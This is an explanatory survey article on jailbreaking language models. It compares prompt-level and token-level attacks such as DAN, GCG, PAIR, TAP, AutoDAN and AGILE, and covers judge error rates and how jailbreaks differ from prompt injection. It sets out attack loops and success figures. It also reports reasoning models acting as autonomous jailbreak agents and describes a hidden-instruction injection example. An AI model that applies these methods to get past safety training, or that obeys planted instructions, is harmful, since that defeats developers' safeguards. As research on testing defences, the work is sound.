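# Prompt-level jailbreaks: how attacks made of ordinary language work and how far they control a model's output

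## What distinguishes a prompt-level jailbreak from a token-level one

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model produce something it was trained to refuse or that its developer's policy prohibits. Researchers usually sort jailbreaks into two classes. A prompt-level jailbreak is written in readable language and works through the meaning of the request, such as by wrapping the question in a story or giving it a respectable purpose. A token-level jailbreak is found by searching over individual units of text, and the result is often a string that reads as nonsense. One claim is that readable prompts can stop a model from refusing but give the attacker little control over what it then writes, whereas optimised strings let the attacker come closer to dictating the output. Whether that holds depends partly on how the two classes are defined, and several well-known attacks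 have features of both.

### Tokens, refusals and the measurement of success

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, typically of some tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a prompt of n tokens and a response of L tokens, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write it as

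$$q(x_{n+1:n+L}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{L} q(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}),$$

where q stands for the target model, the model under attack.

A model trained only on internet text will continue a dangerous request much as it continues any other. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods developers use to change this: instruction tuning on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward; and direct preference optimisation, which fits the model to such preferences without a separate reward model. These methods change next-token probabilities so that an apology becomes the most likely continuation of a dangerous request. The other continuations remain possible but unlikely, and a jailbreak is an input that makes them likely again.

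Attacks differ in the access they need. With black-box access, the attacker can send prompts and read replies, as any customer of a commercial service can. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's weights and can use them to compute exact probabilities, hidden states (the numbers one layer of the model passes to the next) and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect a chosen probability.

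A judge must also decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Chao and colleagues state the attacker's problem as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response that the target model gives to P. The attack success rate is the share of attempted goals for which the judge finds that the attack worked, so it depends considerably on the choice of judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompt-response pairs. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority on 88% of the pairs. Those of Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, matched on 76%. It raised a false alarm on 7% of the pairs that were not jailbreaks and missed 47% of those that were. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because they wanted few false alarms and a test that others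 could repeat, so their success rates are probably too low. Wang and colleagues count a response as a success only if a GPT-based judge gives it the top harmfulness score of 5. These differences in judging alone make rates from different papers hard to compare.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right),$$

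which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives each token of a sentence a probability of one quarter, the sentence has perplexity 4. At one in a thousand per token, it has perplexity 1,000. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings of tokens score high, so an operator can screen inputs by rejecting whatever exceeds a threshold. The value depends on which model does the scoring, and a low one is no evidence that a text is harmless.

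Control over output can matter in multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents exchange messages to produce a joint result. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. An attacker who wants to swing such a debate needs an agent to keep to a chosen position when challenged, which takes much more control than getting it to fail to refuse once.

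### Prompts written by hand

Users wrote the first chatbot jailbreaks. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which asked the chatbot to play a character without restrictions. A Reddit user posted it in 2022, and many variants followed. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) gathered 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website by 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers labelled the prompts independently, compared their labels and repeated the process until they agreed on ten patterns, grouped into three types.

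Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question, as in role play. It occurs in 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%). Privilege escalation, where the prompt asserts that the model is in an unrestricted mode, occurs in 17.96%. Attention shifting, which turns the request into a different task such as translating or continuing a text, occurs in 6.41%. The shares total more than 100% because one prompt can combine several patterns.

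The same team then combined each of the 78 prompts with 40 forbidden questions and tried every combination five times on both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They judged the answers by hand. GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Privilege-escalation prompts that combined several techniques were more likely to succeed than the rest.

Such prompts took ingenuity to write, and because they circulated publicly, developers could find and block them. They also transferred poorly between models. Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most successful templates from the same website and found average success rates of 56% on Vicuna-13B, an open model, 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on two Claude models. The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and choosing the ten best templates raised the success rates.

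### Two definitions

Chao and colleagues drew the distinction between prompt-level and token-level jailbreaks that much later work repeats. They describe prompt-level jailbreaks as "social-engineering-based, semantically meaningful prompts" that elicit objectionable content. Token-level jailbreaks optimise the set of tokens that the target model receives. Prompt-level attacks required human time and imagination, while token-level attacks needed hundreds of thousands of queries and gave results that people could not interpret. Chao and colleagues designed PAIR, in which an attacker model writes and revises prompts, to produce readable jailbreaks without the human labour.

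This definition describes both the text and its origin. In early 2023 that caused few problems, because people wrote fluent prompts and algorithms produced gibberish. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the two classes unchanged in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models. Wang and colleagues added a third property, the attacker's access to the model. They describe token-level attacks as "typically" white-box and prompt-level attacks as "generally" black-box, which allows for quite a few exceptions.

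Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) set a stricter test in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of defences for locally run models. They call a jailbreak semantic if it is fluent natural language, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would neutralise the attack. There is no such run because the adversarial content lies in the claims and requests of the prompt as a whole.

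A harmless example shows what the second condition adds. An assistant has been told never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. One user asks for the ending and appends a string of odd symbols that happens to work. Deleting the symbols leaves the bare request, which the assistant refuses. Another user asks for a lecture on how the novelist plants her clues, chapter by chapter, through to the last. The lecture is itself the way of asking for the ending, so deleting it would leave no request.

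Many of the hand-written prompts of 2023 were templates with a slot for the question, so deleting the template would also leave a bare request. They pass the second condition only because the template is too long to count as "compact". Rababah and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts are usually about three times as long as ordinary ones, but Pratap and colleagues give no figure for how short a removable part has to be.

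Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with the token-level attacks, alongside AutoDAN, which breeds prompts with a genetic algorithm, and GCG, which uses gradients to search for a suffix. This seems odd at first, because PAIR is the model case of a prompt-level attack under the definition by Chao and colleagues. Pratap and colleagues argue that in all three attacks the adversarial content sits in a compact region, the strings are statistically unusual, and small edits break them. They have good evidence for GCG, because Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. They cite no comparable figure for PAIR or AutoDAN, and the published measurements for AutoDAN suggest that its prompts do not have such high perplexity. A PAIR prompt that reads as an ordinary paragraph would seem to meet at least the fluency condition of their own definition of a prompt-level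 attack.

The two teams wanted the label for different purposes, which helps explain their disagreement. Chao and colleagues were sorting attacks by whether they work through meaning or through an optimised string. Pratap and colleagues were auditing defences, and their token-level class is in effect the set of automated attacks that designers had built and tested those defences against. Their semantic class is a corpus of 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, with some of their own. These prompts use role play, personas, hypothetical scenarios and goals split over several turns. So their line falls roughly between machine-made prompts and prompts in public circulation. Their findings about "semantic" attacks concern the latter, and extending them to PAIR would take a further argument.

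### Attacks that fall between the classes

The distinction is clearer if one asks separately what the attacker searches over, how the finished prompt reads, and what objective guides the search. GCG is token-level in all three respects. It searches over tokens, the resulting prompt reads as nonsense, and the objective is the probability of a target string, the exact text that should begin the reply. A hand-written role play is prompt-level in all three. Several later attacks are token-level in some respects and prompt-level in others.

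*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a DAN prompt and uses a language model to rewrite it into a varied population. It scores each candidate by the log-probability that the target model, given the candidate and the forbidden question, begins its reply with the target string. The best candidates pass unchanged into the next round. The method alters others by swapping sentences between pairs, rewriting some of the text further, and replacing words with near-synonyms that did well elsewhere in the population. The loop stops when the reply contains no refusal phrase or the search reaches its limit.

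AutoDAN uses exactly the same objective as GCG, but its prompts read as prose. Their perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was between 37 and 54, compared with 23 for the hand-written DAN prompt and between 459 and 1,532 for GCG. On Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, AutoDAN got responses without refusal phrases for 60.8% of the requests, compared with 45.4% for GCG and 2.3% for the original DAN prompt. A good part of AutoDAN's success came from starting with a human-written jailbreak. A simpler version of the algorithm reached 27.3% when it started from a plain instruction of similar length and 41.5% when it started from the DAN prompt.

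Liu and colleagues also found that prompts developed on Vicuna-7B worked on another open model, Guanaco-7B, for 70.6% of requests, compared with 11.9% for GCG's strings. They suspect that readable prompts exploit weaknesses many models share, while gradient search overfits to the model it is run on. However, readable prompts don't always transfer well, and the same Vicuna prompts succeeded on Llama-2 only 6.4% of the time.

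A second attack named *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an even purer hybrid. It uses gradients to build a prompt from nothing, one token at a time from left to right. It chooses each token by the sum of two scores: a jailbreak score for how much the token raises the probability of the target string, and a readability score for how probable the token is as a continuation of the text so far. Almost anything can follow "by" in English, so the jailbreak score determines the choice there. Hardly anything but "ing" can follow "by inject", so the readability score dominates. The resulting prompts had lower perplexity than typical user prompts. They also showed strategies familiar from hand-written jailbreaks, although the search had no examples of them. The method is token-level and requires white-box access, but a person who saw only the resulting prompts would classify the attack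 as prompt-level.

In both AutoDANs the target is still one exact string. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, change the objective itself. They define the goal as maximising the total probability of all responses that comply with the request and share a meaning, whatever their wording:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}P(y\mid q, x),$$

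where q is now the forbidden query, x the added text and 𝒴 the set of equivalent answers. (The full definition also requires each answer in the set to clear a minimum probability.) "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" would count as the same answer to a question about France.

An exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 and a limit of 40 tokens allow about 1.61 × 10^180 full-length sequences. The method therefore extends prompts token by token and drops those whose perplexity exceeds a limit. Lian and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.41% over 18 models, with 100% on 11 of them. The search maximises the probability of one representative answer, and a theorem about coherent text is supposed to extend the result to other answers with the same meaning. The method may thus be closer to an attack that targets an exact string than the definition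 suggests. The two still differ in how far they control the output, because an attacker who accepts any wording with the right meaning does not choose the exact words.

AGILE, an attack by Wang and colleagues, starts as a prompt-level attack and moves toward a token-level one. First, a language model generates a conversation and rewrites the forbidden request to fit it. The attack then makes small word-level edits to the rewritten request, guided by classifiers that read the target model's hidden states. One of these classifiers predicts with about 90% accuracy whether the model will refuse. Making the edits requires white-box access, but the finished text can then be sent to a closed model as an ordinary message. On Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, AGILE succeeded for 76% of the requests with the best settings found in a search. A perplexity filter reduced that by less than 4%.

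In ablations, Wang and colleagues removed parts of AGILE to measure how much each contributed. The first stage brought the largest gain, and the edits brought a smaller one. Success dropped sharply on most models when they stopped rewriting the request, but removing the invented conversation made little difference, which surprised them. Choosing the words to edit at random, instead of by the model's attention scores, still gave a 72.5% success rate on Llama-3-8B. AGILE combines both classes of jailbreak, but most of its success seems to come from the prompt-level part.

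*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that involves no search. It uses the surrounding context to change what an ordinary word stands for within a conversation. Reading the model's hidden states layer by layer, the researchers found the word's everyday meaning in the early layers and the substituted meaning in the later ones. They call the attack representation-level and present it as a bridge between prompt-level and token-level attacks.

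That name describes their explanation of why the attack works, and it is doubtful whether it picks out a third kind of input, since every prompt alters a model's internal representations. As text, the prompt is readable apart from one or two words that seem out of place. The condition about removable parts gives an awkward verdict here. Yona and colleagues report that a single sentence of context can be enough, and without that sentence there would presumably be no attack left, so on the strict definition a jailbreak that works wholly through meaning would fail to count as semantic. (Their headline figure of 74% on Llama-3.3-70B needs some care too. It is an average of graded scores for how specific and convincing the answers were, and so is not the share of goals for which the attack succeeded.)

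The table sets these attacks beside the clear cases. The perplexities are those that Liu and colleagues measured with GPT-2.

| Attack | What the attacker searches over | How the result reads | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written role play | Whole prompts, by trial and error | Fluent (DAN: 23) | A person's reading of the reply |
| GCG | Tokens of a suffix | Nonsense (459 to 1,532) | Probability of a target string |
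| PAIR | Whole prompts | Fluent | The judge's verdict |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Sentences and words | Fluent (37 to 54) | Probability of a target string |
| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Tokens, left to right | Fluent | Target string and readability together |
| Semantic Representation Attack | Tokens, added one by one | Fluent, by a perplexity limit | Probability of a representative answer |
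| AGILE | A rewritten request, then single words | Mostly fluent | Classifiers on hidden states |
| Representation hijacking | Nothing | Readable, with odd words | Nothing |

Attackers have produced fluent prompts with almost every kind of objective, including GCG's, so a prompt's readability is a poor guide to how much of the answer its author could control. If attacks made of ordinary language do give weaker control, a likelier reason than their readability is that most of them aim only to pass a judge's yes-or-no test, which many different answers would pass.

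### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and Rababah and colleagues complain that earlier surveys conflated them. A jailbreak gets a model to bypass its safety training and produce content it should not give anyone. A prompt injection uses untrusted text to override the instructions an application's developer gave the model, and the resulting output may be harmless in itself.

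Suppose a company's service summarises web pages, and one page contains a hidden line telling any model that reads it to recommend a certain brand of tea. If the model complies, the fault is that it followed an instruction in material it was only supposed to summarise, not that it recommended tea, which developers don't train models to refuse to do. Rababah and colleagues call this an indirect injection because the attacker planted the text in data that the model would read later, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types the overriding instruction into the application. They count prompt leaking, the extraction of an application's hidden instructions, as a separate attack.

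Early papers distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection less strictly. Liu and colleagues, who catalogued hand-written prompts, describe jailbreaking as a process that uses prompt injection. The difference probably mattered little when the usual attack was a message that one person typed into a chat window. The techniques also overlap. Zhu and colleagues changed the objective of their AutoDAN attack and used it to extract system prompts.

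The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters for output control because a jailbreak may count as a success whenever the model supplies some version of the forbidden content, whereas an injection usually aims at a specific result. An attack can also be both. In a multi-agent system, where one agent's output is another's input, a message that overrides the receiving agent's instructions is an injection. If it also obtains something the agent should have refused, it is a jailbreak too.

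## Refining prompts with an attacker model

A person who writes a jailbreak by hand sends a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. Another language model can do the same. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) established this approach in October 2023, and several later methods keep its loop but change the search around it. However, keeping the attacker model on task is harder than it sounds.

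### How PAIR works

Chao and colleagues begin by giving the attacker model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that names the goal and includes some examples. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, along with a short assessment of what the last attempt got wrong and what to change. The target model receives the candidate and replies. A judge reads both and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. A score of 1 ends the search. Otherwise the prompt, the reply and the score join the attacker's conversation history C, and the attacker tries again:

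$$P\sim q_A(C),\qquad R\sim q_T(P),\qquad S=\mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R),\qquad C\leftarrow C+[P,R,S].$$

Here q_A is the attacker and q_T is the target. The attacker writes each prompt using the whole history, but the target receives only the current prompt P, so it cannot detect that a request is a reworded version of an earlier one. This also limits the attacker, which has to fit the whole attack into one message and cannot build up trust over several.

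Suppose the target is hosting a guessing game and has instructions to keep the name of a bird secret. The bird is a heron, and the attacker's goal is to get the name.

In the first round, the attacker sends a prompt requesting the name outright and giving a friendly reason. The target declines and the judge returns 0. The attacker assesses the request as too direct.

In the second round, the attacker requests a short poem about the mystery bird. The target writes about long legs and still water without naming the bird, so the judge again returns 0. This time the attacker can infer from the reply that the target will talk about the bird as long as the prompt doesn't ask what it is.

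In the third round, the attacker model sends a prompt requesting the host's diary entry from the evening after the game. The entry mentions the heron, the judge returns 1, and the search stops. The target processes each message as if it were the first.

Chao and colleagues run many such conversations in parallel. Their standard setting is 30 streams of at most 3 steps each, so PAIR sends at most 90 queries for each goal. They chose many short streams after trying streams of up to 12 steps, in which the first or second query was most likely to succeed and later ones added less and less. Performance fell in streams of more than 50 steps because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

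This suggests that refinement contributes less to PAIR than its name implies. Much of its strength seems to come from making many different first attempts. The attempts differ partly because the streams use three system prompts, built around role play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority (categories taken from research on persuasion). The role-play prompt produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B.

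### What PAIR achieved, and how the judge affected the count

The main test used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 forbidden behaviours in ten categories, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the behaviours against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. The rates were much lower for Llama-2-7B (4%), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%). All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the figures don't show how a current model would fare.

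PAIR needed an average of 10 queries per success on Vicuna and 23.7 on GPT-4, whereas GCG used about 256,000 queries per behaviour and succeeded on 56% of behaviours with Vicuna. An average PAIR run against Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. PAIR's query averages leave out failures, though. The average of 13.7 for Claude Instant comes from three successes, and an attacker would usually have used all 90 queries on that model without succeeding.

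PAIR's prompts also worked on models they were not written for. Of those that succeeded on GPT-4, 71% also succeeded on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini. Prompts found on Vicuna transferred less well. On GPT-4, 27% of them succeeded, compared with 4% of the strings GCG found on Vicuna, though GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5 (57% compared with 52%). Almost nothing transferred to Llama-2 or the Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute the transfer to weaknesses that models share, much as Liu and colleagues did for AutoDAN. That explanation fits most of these results, but not GCG's higher success rate on GPT-3.5.

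All these counts depend on the judge. If exactly 50 of 100 replies were jailbreaks, then at the error rates Chao and colleagues measured, GPT-4 would count about 54 (16% false alarms, 7% missed), Llama Guard 30 (7% and 47%), and a small BERT-based classifier 15 (4% and 74%). A rule that looks for refusal phrases would also count about 54, but 11 or 12 of those would be false alarms. So changing only the judge could change a reported success rate by a factor of more than three.

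The judge's errors also matter inside the loop, because PAIR stops at the first reply that the judge accepts. A single false alarm among 90 replies is therefore enough to record a success. These errors are evidently not spread at random across failed replies. If a judge wrongly accepted 7% of them at random, nearly every long search would end in a false success, yet Llama Guard accepted none of the replies from Claude 2.1, possibly as many as 9,000. Plain refusals are probably easy to recognise, and the errors presumably concentrate on partial or evasive answers. More queries produce more of these answers, so a larger budget may record more successes partly because the judge has more chances to make a mistake.

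### Branching, pruning and drift

PAIR's separate streams don't learn from one another, and the attacker in each begins with much the same history. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Attacks* that many of the attacker's first attempts therefore used nearly identical strategies. They also found that most of its prompts were off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for the information in the original goal. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), addresses both problems.

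TAP grows a tree of prompts. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in the tree. An evaluator model compares each variation with the original goal and deletes those that no longer ask for the same thing. The rest are sent to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, along with their histories, and starts another round, up to a limit of ten. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

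In the guessing game, drift could begin after the second round, when the attacker has learned that the target will write poems. The attacker could then ask for a poem about water birds in general, and after that for advice on writing nature poetry. The target would give longer, friendlier replies and wouldn't refuse, but the attacker would be further from getting the heron's name than when it started.

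Mehrotra and colleagues observed that the attacker was more likely to write an off-topic prompt if its previous one had been off-topic, by up to 50%. They had considered leaving off-topic attempts in the history so that the attacker could learn from those failures. Keeping them may have had the opposite effect because language models tend to continue whatever text they are given.

The person running the attack steers the attacker model with written instructions, but within a few steps those instructions often fail to keep it on the goal. This is the first sign in the record that ordinary language gives only loose control. Any method that rewrites the request can lose its original aim. GCG avoids this problem because it leaves the request unchanged and searches only for a string to add to it. TAP uses a second model to check every candidate and discard those that have strayed from the goal,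 but this doesn't make the attacker model itself less likely to stray.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an older dataset. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The table gives the results for seven of the nine targets, with TAP's figure first in each pair.

| Target | Success by GPT-4's verdict | Success by human verdict | Mean queries |
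|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% / 94% | 84% / 82% | 11.8 / 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 66.4 / 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90% / 60% | 74% / 60% | 28.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% / 44% | 76% / 58% | 22.5 / 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 78% | 88% / 62% | 16.2 / 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% / 81% | 76% / 62% | 12.4 / 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% / 24% | 42% / 22% | 116.2 / 55.0 |

TAP did better on every target, and on most of them it used fewer queries. The query averages include failed searches, unlike those of Chao and colleagues. TAP could send up to 400 queries per goal, but it pruned so heavily that it averaged 66 even on Llama-2, where it nearly always failed. Its advantage on the GPT models therefore comes from a better organised search, not a larger budget. But on Claude 3 Opus it used twice as many queries, which may explain some of its lead. The counts cover only queries to the target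 and leave out TAP's many calls to the evaluator, so its saving in total computation is smaller than its saving in queries.

TAP's lead over PAIR is much smaller when humans judge the results. On GPT-4-Turbo, it falls from 40 percentage points to 18. GPT-4 both guided the searches and judged the results, so any answer it wrongly scored as a 10 ended the search and counted as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues put its false-alarm rate at 13%. The human raters also accepted more of PAIR's results on GPT-4-Turbo than GPT-4 had, perhaps because they did not require a perfect score.

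Mehrotra and colleagues tested which parts of TAP mattered by removing them one at a time, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times per goal and counted the goal as a success if any repeat worked. Without the check for drift, success fell to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The queries rose because the target also had to answer off-topic prompts. They suggest success fell because off-topic prompts could fill all ten places in the tree and push out prompts that still pursued the goal. This is plausible because off-topic prompts often get cooperative answers.

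They did not test the removal of pruning by score on its own, but another of their experiments gives some evidence about its effect. When the evaluator could give only a yes or a no, TAP succeeded on 86% of the requests. A yes ends the search, so all the prompts that survive a round have the same score, and the choice of which ten to keep must be arbitrary. The success rate did not fall, so ranking the failures seems to add little, at least on this target. The evaluator is apparently more important for catching drift and recognising a success.

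The evaluator has to recognise a successful jailbreak reliably. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, success on GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5-Turbo often labelled failed attempts as successful, so the search stopped too early, after an average of 4.4 queries, with a prompt that didn't work. If a poor judge is used only for the final count, it inflates the attack's measured success rate instead of making the attack fail.

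### Attackers that store strategies

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each goal. AutoDAN-Turbo, a system from 2024, gives the attacker a memory that carries over between goals. Despite its name, it is closer to PAIR than to the genetic search of AutoDAN. When a revised prompt scores higher than the one before it, another model summarises the difference as a strategy and adds it to a library. On later goals, the attacker looks up strategies that helped when a target gave a similar reply. This should improve the attacker's early attempts, where PAIR had most of its success. Building the library also takes queries, so the number used on a new goal understates the total.

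### Reasoning models as attackers

The next step was to let the attacker model plan the attack itself. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer. Each attacker received one system prompt with the goal and some general advice, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without further help. Unlike PAIR's targets, these could see the whole conversation, so an attacker could begin with harmless talk and work up to the request.

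The test set contained 70 harmful requests in seven categories. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a reply as a success only at a score of 5, which meant the instructions were detailed enough for a layperson to follow. They checked some of the answers by hand but could not confirm that the rest were accurate.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer. The rates for single attackers are 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3. These rates also seem to be pooled across targets, because their confidence intervals fit a sample of 70 requests and would be much narrower for the 630 conversations each attacker held. If so, DeepSeek-R1 got a full answer to 90% of the requests from at least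 one of nine targets, and its success rate against a typical target was lower.

The targets differed even more. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Llama 3.1 70B to 33%. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for two requests out of 70 (2.86%). All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues put each request directly to the targets. The average score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer only about 4% of the time, so the conversations clearly made a difference. But the experiment can't show that the attackers' reasoning ability did, because it didn't test a non-reasoning model with the same instructions and the same ten turns. Qwen3, also a large reasoning model, mostly failed as an attacker. The persuasive strategies the attackers used were largely the ones listed in their system prompt.

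The attackers' behaviour after a success is more informative about control. Their instructions were to keep asking for more detail and never back away. Grok 3 Mini did keep going, and the harm scores in its conversations stayed high or rose. DeepSeek-R1 typically stopped after one success, sometimes refusing to continue on ethical grounds and sometimes summarising what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more. Qwen3 tended to tell the target its strategy, and at times confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

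These failures resemble the drift in PAIR, since a model again departed from its written instructions as the conversation went on. An attacker who wants a single harmful answer can tolerate this, because one successful turn out of ten is enough. It would be a more serious problem for anyone who needed a model to behave in a particular way throughout the conversation.

### Personas, better attackers and more queries

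A search that succeeds more often may have a better attacker, or it may have made more attempts. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairly direct comparison of these explanations. It runs several TAP searches in parallel and gives each attacker a different invented identity, such as a student or a doctor. A model first rewords the goal to suit the persona. The attacker also receives a few "strategy cards", short descriptions of a tactic with examples. All the searches end when any one succeeds.

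The team used six personas with two cards each and the 50 AdvBench requests from the TAP experiments. The target was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows success rates, with the mean number of queries per request in brackets. The last column is for a version that discards candidates too similar to earlier ones. The team tried this version with three of the five attackers.

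| Attacker model | TAP | With personas and cards | The same, without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% (69) | 98.0% (136) | 96.1% (70) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% (56) | 97.3% (90) | 94.6% (62) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% (53) | 99.3% (99) | not tested |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% (37) | 98.7% (169) | 87.3% (96) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% (30) | 100.0% (88) | not tested |

In the TAP column, results depend heavily on the attacker model. Replacing Granite 4.0 H Tiny with Kimi K2.5 raised success from 41% to 94% and cut the number of queries by more than half. Size does not explain the difference, since Granite 3.3 with 8 billion parameters did far better than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Chao and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker in PAIR than the much smaller Vicuna (69% compared with 78%). They suspected that GPT-3.5 was hindered by its safety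 training and was worse at keeping to the required format.

Extra queries can't explain the gain from personas and cards for two of the attackers. With near-duplicates removed, Granite 4.0 H Tiny rose from 41% to 96% and Llama 3.3 from 58% to 95%, each with nearly the same number of queries as plain TAP. Granite 3.3 8B gained nothing under that condition, even with more than twice as many queries as TAP. It gained ten points in the full version, but used over four times as many queries as TAP.

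Mixtral's gain could also come mostly from repetition. If TAP had made two further passes over the requests that Mixtral missed, it would have reached about 97% with some 74 queries per request, assuming that those requests were no harder than the rest. They probably were harder, so the estimate is generous to plain TAP. Still, 99% with 99 queries is weak evidence that the personas help.

Morasso and colleagues also tested the two additions separately. With Llama 3.3 as the attacker, the strategy cards alone accounted for 34.7 of the 39.6 points gained, and with Granite 3.3 8B for 7.3 of the 10. The personas mainly increased the number of different successful prompts found for each request, which is useful for collecting test cases, but most attackers would need only one. The method's name is therefore somewhat misleading, since most of the improvement in success seems to come from giving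 the attacker a wider choice of tactics than it had in plain TAP. Plain TAP's successful prompts relied heavily on role play, as PAIR's had.

Some attackers, notably Kimi K2.5, wrote prompts that made the target open its reply with an affirmative sentence. Morasso and colleagues suspect this came from TAP's instructions to the attacker, which include a target string for the opening of the reply. A readable prompt can evidently control the exact wording of a small part of the output, but an affirmative first sentence doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will comply.

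The personas may also reintroduce drift. In a shorter paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) set out an algorithm that checks for drift by comparing each candidate prompt with the persona's reworded goal, not the original. In the guessing game, a teacher persona might turn "find out the secret bird" into "prepare a quiz about water birds". A prompt could then match the reworded goal without asking for the secret. Only the evaluator's final score could catch this, and the evaluator was GPT-OSS 120B, the same model as the target. On a sample of replies, its agreement with one human annotator was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the near-perfect success rates may include answers to prompts that had drifted from the original goal.

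## Prompts that persuade or misrepresent their purpose

Many of the prompts that PAIR finds rely on role play or claimed authority. Other researchers have studied such appeals specifically, and they describe the prompts sometimes as persuasive and sometimes as deceptive. The two words mean different things, and neither describes all of the prompts.

### Persuasion and deception

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, define persuasion as the process by which one person changes another's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* adds a condition from psychology, that the persuader must intend to change the other party's mental state. People disagree about whether a language model has mental states, but a prompt can change its behaviour. Neither definition mentions truth. Deception means trying to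 make someone believe something false, and a deceiver need not give the target a reason to comply.

In the earlier example, an assistant must not reveal the ending of a detective novel. Suppose a user writes that she has finished the book, so there is no surprise left to spoil, and asks who did it. Her argument is honest if she has finished the book and deceptive if she hasn't. The prompt is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from it alone whether she is deceiving the assistant, and the model usually has no other way to check.

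Fiction is a harder case because a user who asks for a scene in which the detective explains his reasoning asserts nothing false; everyone knows the scene is invented. The user misrepresents the request only if he wants the culprit's name and has no interest in the scene.

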